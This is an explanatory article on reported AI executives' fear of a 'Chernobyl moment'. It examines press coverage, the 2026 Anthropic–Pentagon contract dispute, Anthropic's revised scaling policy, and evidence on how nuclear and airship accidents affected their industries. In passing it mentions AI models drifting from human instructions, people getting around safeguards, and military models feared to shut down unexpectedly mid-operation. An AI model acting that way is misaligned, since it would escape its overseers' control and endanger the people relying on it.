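# AI Executives' Fear of a Chernobyl-Style Disaster

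## What The Economist reported in March 2026

A "Chernobyl moment" for artificial intelligence (AI) is a deadly or ruinous disaster in which AI plays some part. The name refers to the April 1986 reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, which many people still associate with nuclear energy as a whole. On 5 March 2026, The Economist reported in *An AI disaster is getting ever closer* that the heads of AI companies privately worry about such a moment. Soon afterwards, Tangermann retold the story in stronger terms in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, published by the technology site Futurism. He wrote that such a disaster was the leaders' foremost worry, that they thought it was only a matter of time, and that it would make the public see AI itself as toxic.

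Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools and often the internet. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to try to stop its models from causing or assisting harm. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot recall it.

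### One sentence and its retellings

The Economist reported AI bosses' fear in a single sentence, about halfway through a long article. It wrote that they privately "fret" about a "Chernobyl moment", meaning a "deadly or ruinous" disaster in which AI is "implicated". This definition is broad enough to include disasters that kill nobody and disasters that AI contributed to but didn't cause, such as an attack on a power grid by people who used a chatbot for part of the work.

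In that sentence, The Economist named no executives, quoted none and did not say how many were worried, so a reader cannot tell whether it meant two or twenty. It did not rank this worry against the executives' others or give the probability of a disaster. Nor did it write that they regard a disaster as certain, or that they expect one to discredit their industry. It came closest to indicating how worried they are in the next paragraph, which opens by mentioning "scenarios keeping AI bosses awake at night", a common figure of speech, before turning to hacking and biological weapons.

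The same issue carried a leader (an unsigned editorial) titled *AI danger gets real*, which attributed the warning to different people. It said that "experts in the field" were predicting a catastrophe, and that some of them warned of a "Chernobyl moment". It also defined the term slightly differently, as a use of AI that "leads to" a disaster with huge economic damage or loss of life. Unlike the briefing, the leader suggested that perhaps the best outcome to hope for would be a small disaster that jolted America and China into taking precautions, something closer to Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979.

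| | Briefing: *An AI disaster is getting ever closer* | Leader: The Economist, *AI danger gets real* | Futurism: Tangermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who worries | "AI bosses", in private | "Experts in the field" | "Tech leaders" and CEOs |
| Rank among their worries | None given | None given | "Really top of mind" |
| Likelihood | Rising; no estimate | Rising; no estimate | A question of "when", no longer of "if" |
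| Effect on the AI industry | None stated | A small disaster might bring safety precautions | The disaster would taint the whole field |

Futurism's additions have different origins. Tangermann credited "top of mind" to The Economist's reporting, but neither Economist article contains anything like it. The body of the Futurism article attributes the warning about tainting the field to "experts", and the only one it quotes is Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who had compared AI's prospects to the fate of airships after the Hindenburg. The picture caption attributes the same fear to chief executives. Tangermann arrived at "when" by adding up several dangers he had listed, and no executive in the article says it. The only AI boss quoted, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, expressed doubt, writing that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for the power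 they were about to receive. The article also wrongly attributes the phrase "left-wing nut jobs" to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whereas The Economist attributed it to Donald Trump.

The Economist's reporting supports the claim that some AI bosses privately worry about a deadly or ruinous disaster involving AI. Futurism added the ranking, as well as the claims that such a disaster is inevitable and that it would ruin the industry's name. Those additions could still be true, but they need other evidence.

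### The quarrel with the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prompted both Economist articles. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety. Its main product is Claude, a large language model that is especially good at writing code. The Economist reported that until late February 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were cleared for use on classified military data. The disputed contract was worth $200m, a small sum compared with Anthropic's recent valuation of $380bn.

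Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion. In January Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited two uses of Claude. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

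Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained the two exceptions. One was mass surveillance of Americans. The government may already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI can automatically combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. To the extent that this is legal, he argued, the law has not kept up with the technology. The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei objected mainly because he thought current frontier models were too unreliable to run them, though he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the department had turned down an offer of joint research on making them more reliable.

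According to the same statement, the department threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to force the company to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei said the government had never before applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company. He also observed that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

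On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to wind it down. Hegseth announced that he would apply the label and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Such a ban would have affected customers, suppliers and investors far beyond the Pentagon.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic shares the first two, but OpenAI's contract treats them differently. It permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI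 relied on its own engineering for the rest. It provides the model only through the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. On 2 March it announced extra wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the risk label for Anthropic.

Opinions differ on how far apart the two companies were. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that Jeremy Lewin, an administration official, called OpenAI's terms the same compromise "that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". The Economist judged in its leader that OpenAI's deal superficially resembled what Anthropic had wanted but was closer to what the Pentagon wanted. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theatre".

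That day Anthropic also received the formal letter, which was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He apologised for the tone of the memo and said the company would sue. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

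The courts have since split. Hegseth had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The administration was also divided. In early September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a Pentagon official had restated the exclusion after remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

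On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, while that request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude remains in force, but the wider bans do not.

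Anthropic sponsors The Economist's "Insider" shows, as the leader disclosed. The briefing does not mention the sponsorship, although its writers describe going to Anthropic's offices on 4 March to interview Amodei for one of those shows. The leaked memo derailed the interview that day, but it took place later, and The Economist's podcast page *AI catastrophe could be around the corner* links to it. The sponsorship does not prove slant, and the briefing is unflattering about Anthropic in places, remarking for instance that Amodei's fears of surveillance sound "almost like a sales pitch". Still, the leader takes Anthropic's side in the quarrel, and because the sentence about the fretting bosses does not name them, readers cannot check whether they include Anthropic's.

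### Anthropic loosens its own policy

Anthropic relaxed its own safety rules in the same week. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. At the highest level, as summarized in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company pledged to stop training a model unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

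Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separates the measures that the company expects to take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, to which the company "cannot commit" alone. The reasoning is that developers face a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to build better protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

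Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they could not show that the risks were high either, so it had a weak case when it asked other companies or governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to build some of the protections the old policy envisaged for later models. Anthropic replaced the pledge with duties to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

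In the briefing, The Economist summarised the new promise as "not to be the first AI firm to sell" potentially dangerous systems. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, instead describes a commitment to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, which concerns the quality of safeguards rather than the order of release.

How much the company gave up is also in dispute. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky pointed out that earlier versions had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though people had read the policy as more binding than it was. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. However, GovAI worried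 that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Does punishing restraint make a disaster likelier?

The Economist linked the quarrel to the Chernobyl moment through companies' incentives. AI models can already help people do serious harm, and the briefing cites cases including a theft of Mexican government records. Companies' safeguards reduce the danger, though people keep finding ways around them. Safeguards also take time and money, and most of the pressure on companies discourages them. Investors are nervous about how fast AI firms spend cash. Chinese competitors give away open-weight models, whose makers cannot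 monitor conversations or step in, and have shown little interest in safety. The paper that accompanied DeepSeek's R1 model did not mention safety, and the company took almost a year to add an 11-page appendix, mostly about offensive output. The Economist concluded that "only the reckless will survive" if the US government now hands a "corporate death sentence" to a firm that goes slowly and limits the use of its product.

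The last step is the weakest. It holds only if the government carries out the sentence and the restraint it punishes is the kind that prevents disasters.

Anthropic has survived. The formal designation was far narrower than the threat, and a judge blocked the wider bans. Within a day of Trump's attack, Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, but by September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Caution did not disappear from the industry either. In late April Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the maker of one of the latest models was refusing to release it to the public because it was so powerful.

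The mismatch over the kind of restraint matters more, I think many readers would find, than the question of survival.

The Pentagon objected to two prohibitions in its contract with Anthropic. The rest of the briefing covers hacking, biological weapons and models that drift away from human instructions, but the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to remove its filters against weapons recipes. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and still got a contract. A rival studying the affair would conclude that it should avoid claiming a veto over lawful military uses, but not that safeguards ruin a business.

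Autonomous weapons are the exception, because an unreliable weapon could itself cause a deadly disaster. Amodei feared a model that attacks the wrong people, while the majority on the appeals court gave weight to Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

The timing is also a problem for the argument. Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum and three days before Trump's order, so the punishment cannot explain it. Anthropic cited competitors and the lack of regulation as its reasons. The Economist had described the same pressure well before the quarrel, in *Artificially incautious*, where every company presses ahead because it believes that others would do so if it paused.

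A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. The government is the buyer of military AI, so it can choose its suppliers. It has excluded Anthropic and admitted Elon Musk's xAI, whose model Grok is "widely considered buggier and less reliable", according to The Economist. The Economist also expected the affair to deter some AI firms from bidding for government work. If the cautious firms stay away, the armed forces will be left with less cautious suppliers. The appeals court's ruling strengthens this effect. Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

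### What the bosses might be afraid of

"Fret" could describe several different fears, and they would lead an executive to behave in different ways.

An executive may fear the harm itself, whether deaths or economic ruin. Amodei (2026) expressed this fear in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been in 2023. Someone with this fear has a reason to hold back a dangerous model even if no outsider would ever trace the damage to it.

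Fear of blame, by contrast, covers any disaster involving a company's product, even one the product did little to cause. The Economist's word "implicated" fits this fear well. It gives a company reasons to improve its safeguards, but also to keep quiet about failures and dispute their causes. Futurism's version of the story is mostly about this fear, applied to the whole industry rather than one company. Neither The Economist nor Futurism quotes an executive who expresses it.

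The fear of rivals' recklessness has the most evidence behind it. Anthropic gave it as its reason for changing its policy, and Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without some action by regulators. This fear can lead an executive to support common rules, but it can also be a reason to keep racing, which is the effect *Artificially incautious* describes.

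The last fear is of harsh regulation after a disaster. There is little direct public evidence that AI executives hold this fear, and some of their statements suggest otherwise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in 2023 for urgent rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, possibly under national law. But the industry would help to design these rules, in calm conditions. An executive can want them and still dread the rules a government might write in the weeks after a catastrophe.

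## What nuclear accidents did to the nuclear industry

Nuclear power, the standard example of an industry ruined by catastrophe, only partly fits that description. The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 shaped its politics. But reactor construction had begun to fall before Three Mile Island, and some countries kept building after all three accidents. Chernobyl still did lasting damage to the industry, far out of proportion to the number of people it killed.

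### What happened at the three plants

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products continue to decay. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) puts this heat at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and 1% after a day. It was enough to melt the fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

On 28 March 1979 a water pump at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Backup pumps started, but a valve that maintenance staff had left closed blocked the water for eight minutes. Meanwhile the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. Nothing on the control panel indicated this, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping, and they turned off pumps that the core needed. By the time engineers found the open valve, about half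 the core had melted, though the steel vessel around it held. The same kind of valve had failed eighteen months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse. Engineers there had asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but their request was lost in the administrative process.

Chernobyl was a different kind of accident, a runaway reaction. In most reactors, the cooling water also sustains the reaction, which dies down if the water boils away. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite for this instead, and its water absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, so boiling increased the reactor's power.

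On the night of 25 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether the slowing turbines could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The electricity utility in Kiev had asked them to keep the reactor at half power for most of the day, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. When the staff reduced the power further, it collapsed to about 1% of normal. They should have stopped there, but they pulled out nearly all the control rods to bring the power back up and bypassed the automatic shutdown signals. Once the test began, the water boiled and the power surged. The operators pressed the emergency button, but the rods moved slowly and their graphite ends at first strengthened the reaction. Soviet engineers had known about this flaw since 1983. Two explosions blew the reactor open, and the graphite in the core burned for ten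 days. The plant had no proper containment building, mostly because one would have doubled the cost.

At Fukushima Daiichi, the reactors shut down safely when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The quake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so its diesel generators started. About an hour later, a wave some 14 metres high came over defences built for 5.7 metres and knocked out the generators. Three cores melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded. The Onagawa plant was nearer the epicentre and was hit by waves of similar height, but it stood higher, behind a 14.7-metre wall, and shut down safely. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people from the area sheltered there.

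| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | None | 2 in the explosion, about 50 from high radiation doses | None from radiation at the time |
| Projected later deaths from radiation | None | About 4,000 among the most exposed groups | Too few to detect |
| People displaced | Many residents, for some days | About 315,000 | 85,000 or more |
| Cost | About $1bn for the clean-up | About $68bn for the response and decontamination | About $190bn, by a government estimate of 2016 |

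Csereklyei counts 56 deaths from very high doses at Chernobyl, and other counts differ by a few. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 later deaths among the 200,000 men who cleaned up the site, and roughly 4,000 when it included evacuees and people in the most contaminated districts. Estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher because they include hundreds of millions of people who received very small doses. Nobody can check these estimates by counting, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among the ordinary ones.

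Even so, Csereklyei notes that coal mining and oil extraction killed considerably more people over the same period. The economic damage was much larger relative to the size of the countries that bore it. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), the source of the $68bn figure, also reports that Chernobyl took 22% of Belarus's national budget in 1991 and that Ukraine still spends 5–7% of its government budget on it.

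Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic helps explain why people reacted so much more strongly to reactors than to coal mines. He found in 1987 that the public rated nuclear risks as both unknown and dreaded, seeing them as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to harm later generations. Experts judged the same risks very differently. Chernobyl seemed to confirm the public's view. The Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and monitors in Sweden detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative one rose from 32% to 44%.

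Exposure to fallout also affected votes. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared caesium contamination with election results across Swedish municipalities. Even after he adjusted for earlier views on nuclear power, voters in places with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988.

### Did the accidents stop reactor building?

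The best single measure is the number of reactors on which construction starts each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2021) defines a start as the first major pouring of concrete, usually for the base of the reactor building. Construction started on more than 40 reactors in 1976, but starts fell markedly from 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. They were lower still after Chernobyl. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, there were more than eleven starts in only two of the past 40 years, 2009 and 2010. Fukushima interrupted that revival, and starts fell from 16 in 2010 to four in 2011.

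In March 2025 the think tank CNAS cited much larger declines to warn of a similar backlash against AI. Its article *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, which first appeared in Just Security, associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction globally and says countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

The article attributes the first figure to "statistical analysis" and names no author. The most likely source for both figures is Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), which studied 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concluded that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of reactor construction. The reduction was largest in democracies and in countries that had no nuclear power yet. The study uses a logit model, which estimates how likely a country is to build in a given year. If the 72% comes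 from this study, it describes a change in that likelihood, for example from 10% to 2.8%, and the word "decline" is misleading. A country that starts one reactor may count the same as one that starts six.

This kind of model also can't easily separate the effect of an accident from other changes around the same time. The variable for Three Mile Island in effect compares the years after 1979 with the years before. The later years also brought a second oil shock, record interest rates and slower growth in electricity use. Fuhrmann controlled for economic development and energy security, but any worldwide change that his model left out would be counted as part of the accident's effect.

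Csereklyei got a different answer by measuring how much nuclear capacity 31 countries with nuclear programmes started building each year from 1965 to 2009. Three Mile Island had a strong effect in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide, while Chernobyl had a clear negative effect worldwide. She estimates that without Chernobyl, countries would have started building on average 82% more capacity a year for as long as the effect lasted.

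The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Csereklyei's model uses logarithms, and its coefficient for Chernobyl is −0.82. Taken literally, this means capacity was multiplied by e^−0.82, or 0.44, a fall of 56%. When she allowed for a general downward trend, the coefficient shrank to −0.54, a fall of 42%. Neither percentage is reliable, because both depend on how she handled zeros. In most years most countries started no reactors, and zero has no logarithm, so she added one megawatt to every figure. A country that goes from starting no reactors to starting a single 1,000-megawatt one then shows a thousandfold increase. If she had added 1,000 megawatts instead, the same change would have been a doubling.

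She also estimated how long each accident's effect lasted by running 30,504 regressions for each country and keeping the one that fitted best, which makes it easier to find an effect. Some of the results are plainly coincidences, as she acknowledges. For example, a small Swiss accident in 1969 appears to have held back reactors in China for decades.

Makarin and colleagues counted operating reactors instead of starts, and found that growth slowed sharply in 1986. Before Chernobyl, the average country in their sample of democracies added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and later almost none. The slowdown was much smaller in less democratic countries.

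Reactors take five years or more to build, so those that opened in 1987 were under way long before Chernobyl. A break in openings could mean that the accident delayed half-built plants. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gave this explanation. The break could also be a delayed effect of the collapse in orders during the 1970s, which fits the United States better. Makarin and colleagues observe that the number of American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising after Chernobyl, but the American authorities had issued no construction permits since 1979, so the industry was only finishing the last plants in the queue.

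The paper's evidence on how an accident turns into policy is more useful. It compares votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014 with campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. American newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident than others did. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to raise other questions of public safety. These are correlations from a preliminary draft, but they suggest that Chernobyl mattered partly because nuclear power had organised competitors ready to use the accident against it.

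*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) is the most sceptical study of the effect of accidents. It followed 79 countries from 1950 to 2018 to explain why so few ever built a first reactor. Four factors explained most of the pattern: the size of the economy, growth in electricity demand, dependence on imported energy, and closeness to a major supplier such as the United States or Russia. Accidents played only a minor part. By the early 1990s, hardly any country without a reactor both needed one and could build one.

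These findings are more compatible than they seem, because Brutschin and colleagues looked only at newcomers to nuclear power, while Csereklyei looked at countries that already had nuclear programmes. Together, the studies support a lasting effect from Chernobyl, mostly in democracies, and very little effect from Three Mile Island outside the United States. None of them supports attributing the full fall of 72% or 90% to the accidents themselves.

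### How much did Three Mile Island explain in America?

The United States is the best place to test whether a nuclear accident caused the industry's collapse, because it had both. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reviews the history of each American reactor. The last order came in 1978, the year before the accident. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

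The reasons were mainly economic. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks, growth fell to about 3% a year. Utilities like to keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then peaked at around 20%, a heavy burden for plants that cost a great deal before they earn anything. Builders had also begun many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, and costs rose steeply as they worked out the rest.

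About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979 (Hultman and Koomey 2013), so Three Mile Island can be responsible for at most 60 of every 100. For a rough estimate, suppose the first 40 were spread evenly over the five years from 1974 to 1978, or eight a year. At that pace, another 48 would have been cancelled by the end of 1984 even without the accident, leaving 12 that it might explain. If the pace had held until the middle of 1986, it would account for all 100.

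Assuming a steady pace of cancellations favours the sceptics, because utilities presumably cancelled the easiest projects first, those that existed only on paper, and might have kept the rest. Poberejsky and Gex report that utilities abandoned 32 reactors in the middle of construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident, an increase that no earlier trend predicts. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put a stranded plant in Washington state on the cover of its report on the future of nuclear power. The reactor was 60% complete and had already cost $2.1bn.

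But interest rates peaked in those same years, and the owner of that plant had other problems. It had tried to build five reactors of three different designs at once, and the effort ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. The accident did make half-built plants more expensive, because regulators required changes to them. It also destroyed the industry's credibility, because the industry had told the public that such an accident could not happen.

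Poberejsky and Gex themselves blame the accident for far more. They estimate that without it the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. Their method, called synthetic control, combines data from other countries into a hypothetical United States that matches the real one before 1979, then compares the two after that year. This works only if nothing else happened to the real United States at the same time, but much did, including a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies and moved the risk of cost overruns from customers to investors. The country had 94 working reactors in 2020, so the estimate implies that it would have ended up with about three times as many without the accident, even though its electricity market already had too much capacity in 1979. Attributing 12% of the cancellations to the accident may be too low, but it is a better guide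 to the accident's effect than the estimate of 200 missing reactors.

### Why countries reacted differently

France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs in these decades, though they had no accident like Three Mile Island. France still built so many reactors that it sometimes had to run them below capacity, and in 2020 they produced 71% of its electricity. In Csereklyei's model, France had one of the largest falls in reactor construction after Chernobyl, but she thinks this was more because it already had all the reactors it needed than because of the accident.

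Germany had coal and a strong anti-nuclear movement. It decided on a phase-out in 2000, later softened the decision, and reinstated it after Fukushima. Within three days of the accident, long before anyone had established the causes, the government cancelled the extensions to its reactors' licences. Three months later it committed to closing every plant by 2022. Public opinion alone does not explain this, since Japan, where the accident happened, has not abandoned nuclear power. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors and has restarted some, though IAEA (2025) still listed 19 as suspended in 2024.

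Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island and resolved to give up nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of its plants were still running that year.

In the Soviet Union, Chernobyl coincided with political liberalisation and then the collapse of the state, so the accident's own effect on the nuclear industry is hard to isolate. Csereklyei dates the first new Russian plant after the accident to 2006. Russia has since become a leading exporter of reactors, and Russia and China accounted for all eleven reactors begun in 2025.

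Nuclear power survived the accidents, as the title of Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* suggests. The world had 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reports that reactors generated a record amount of electricity that year. Rapid growth did end, mainly in the rich democracies that had led it. Even so, Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor restarted in 1985 and supplied electricity until 2019, according to Physics Today.

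### What the accidents improved

After the lost warning from Davis-Besse, American utilities realized that they had no reliable way to learn from one another's mistakes. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a presidential commission had criticised the industry's training and attitude to safety. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and grades it. It doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the other utilities hear them, and insurers take them into account. The companies accepted this because a meltdown at one badly run plant would bring new rules, and perhaps closure, even for the best-run plants.

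Utilities also changed their training so that operators practised emergencies on full-scale simulators, and regulators required clearer control rooms and better procedures. Until 1985, American reactors produced about 60% of their theoretical maximum output. By 2000 they produced 90%. Better management probably accounts for much of that rise, though the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s also contributed.

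Just as an incident at Davis-Besse had preceded the similar accident at Three Mile Island, a 1975 accident at a reactor in Leningrad had apparently resembled the one at Chernobyl, but the Soviet authorities never told the staff of other plants. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which exchanges reports of failures and organises inspections by foreign colleagues. Governments promised to notify one another of accidents that might cross borders. Engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors by adding neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems and setting a minimum power level for continuous operation. GZERO Media (2026) describes a wider tightening of safety standards and laws to protect plant workers.

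However, WANO could not compel its members, which included Fukushima's operator. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), an analysis of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents, estimates that even after the reforms, there is a 50% chance of an event as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Because democracies built so few new reactors after Chernobyl, they also kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants are more likely to have accidents.

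### Airships and airliners

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Newsreel cameras filmed the disaster, which killed 36 people. Passenger airships never recovered, and this looks like the clearest case of one accident ending an industry.

The airship industry was already small when the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Britain had given up its airships after the R101 crashed in France in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 dead, and the Macon two years later. By then only Germany was running regular passenger flights across the Atlantic, with two airships. The Hindenburg took two days or more to cross and carried a few dozen passengers. Pan American was already flying passengers across the Pacific in aeroplanes, and began doing so across the Atlantic in 1939.

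The Hindenburg burned because it was filled with hydrogen. After the accident, Germany wanted to use helium, which does not burn, but the United States controlled the supply and refused to sell it because by 1938 it feared a military use. Without the fire, hydrogen airships might have lasted a few more years, but aeroplanes would still have replaced them.

Aeroplanes killed many more people than airships did, but the aeroplane industry grew throughout. The British Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight within three months in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, tested a complete fuselage in a water tank until it split, and traced the fault to metal fatigue. Airlines went on to buy jets, though mostly from Boeing, so the accidents hurt the British manufacturer but not the industry as a whole. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon,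 killing 128 people, and within two years Congress had created a federal agency to control the airspace. After a runway collision in Tenerife killed 583 people in 1977, airlines trained junior crew to challenge their captains.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, several times Chernobyl's direct toll. US regulators grounded the model for about twenty months, which damaged Boeing badly, but passengers kept flying in other aircraft.

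### When an accident sinks an industry

The comparison suggests that the number of deaths matters less than whether customers have an alternative. American utilities could burn coal or, in 1979, build nothing. Airship passengers could take ocean liners and, soon after, aeroplanes. Someone who needs to cross an ocean in a day has to fly, so after a crash the pressure is to make flying safer. France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own, and Csereklyei found that Chernobyl had no negative effect in Japan and a temporary one in South Korea.

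An accident also harms planned reactors more than existing ones. No country shut down its running reactors immediately after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, but governments and investors stopped new ones, which required permits, years of waiting and billions of dollars in advance. An industry that needs repeated permission to build is easy to stop, particularly in a democracy where its competitors are ready to support the opposition. An industry already short of money might stop building even without an accident.

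An accident's effect on an industry also depends on how quickly investigators can explain it and whether they can confine the blame to one design. The Comet's investigators explained its crashes within the year and traced them to a fault in that one aircraft model. At Three Mile Island, nobody could put a camera into the damaged core until 1984. After Chernobyl, Western companies could truthfully say that they did not build reactors like that, but the public had already heard them say that a meltdown could not happen.

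Ukraine had more reason than any other country to give up nuclear power, but in 2020 it still got 51% of its electricity from reactors. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing* describes huge anti-nuclear protests there in 1989, which were tied to anger at Soviet rule. The country then became independent and poor, and it needed the electricity.

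## How the nuclear comparison was applied to AI

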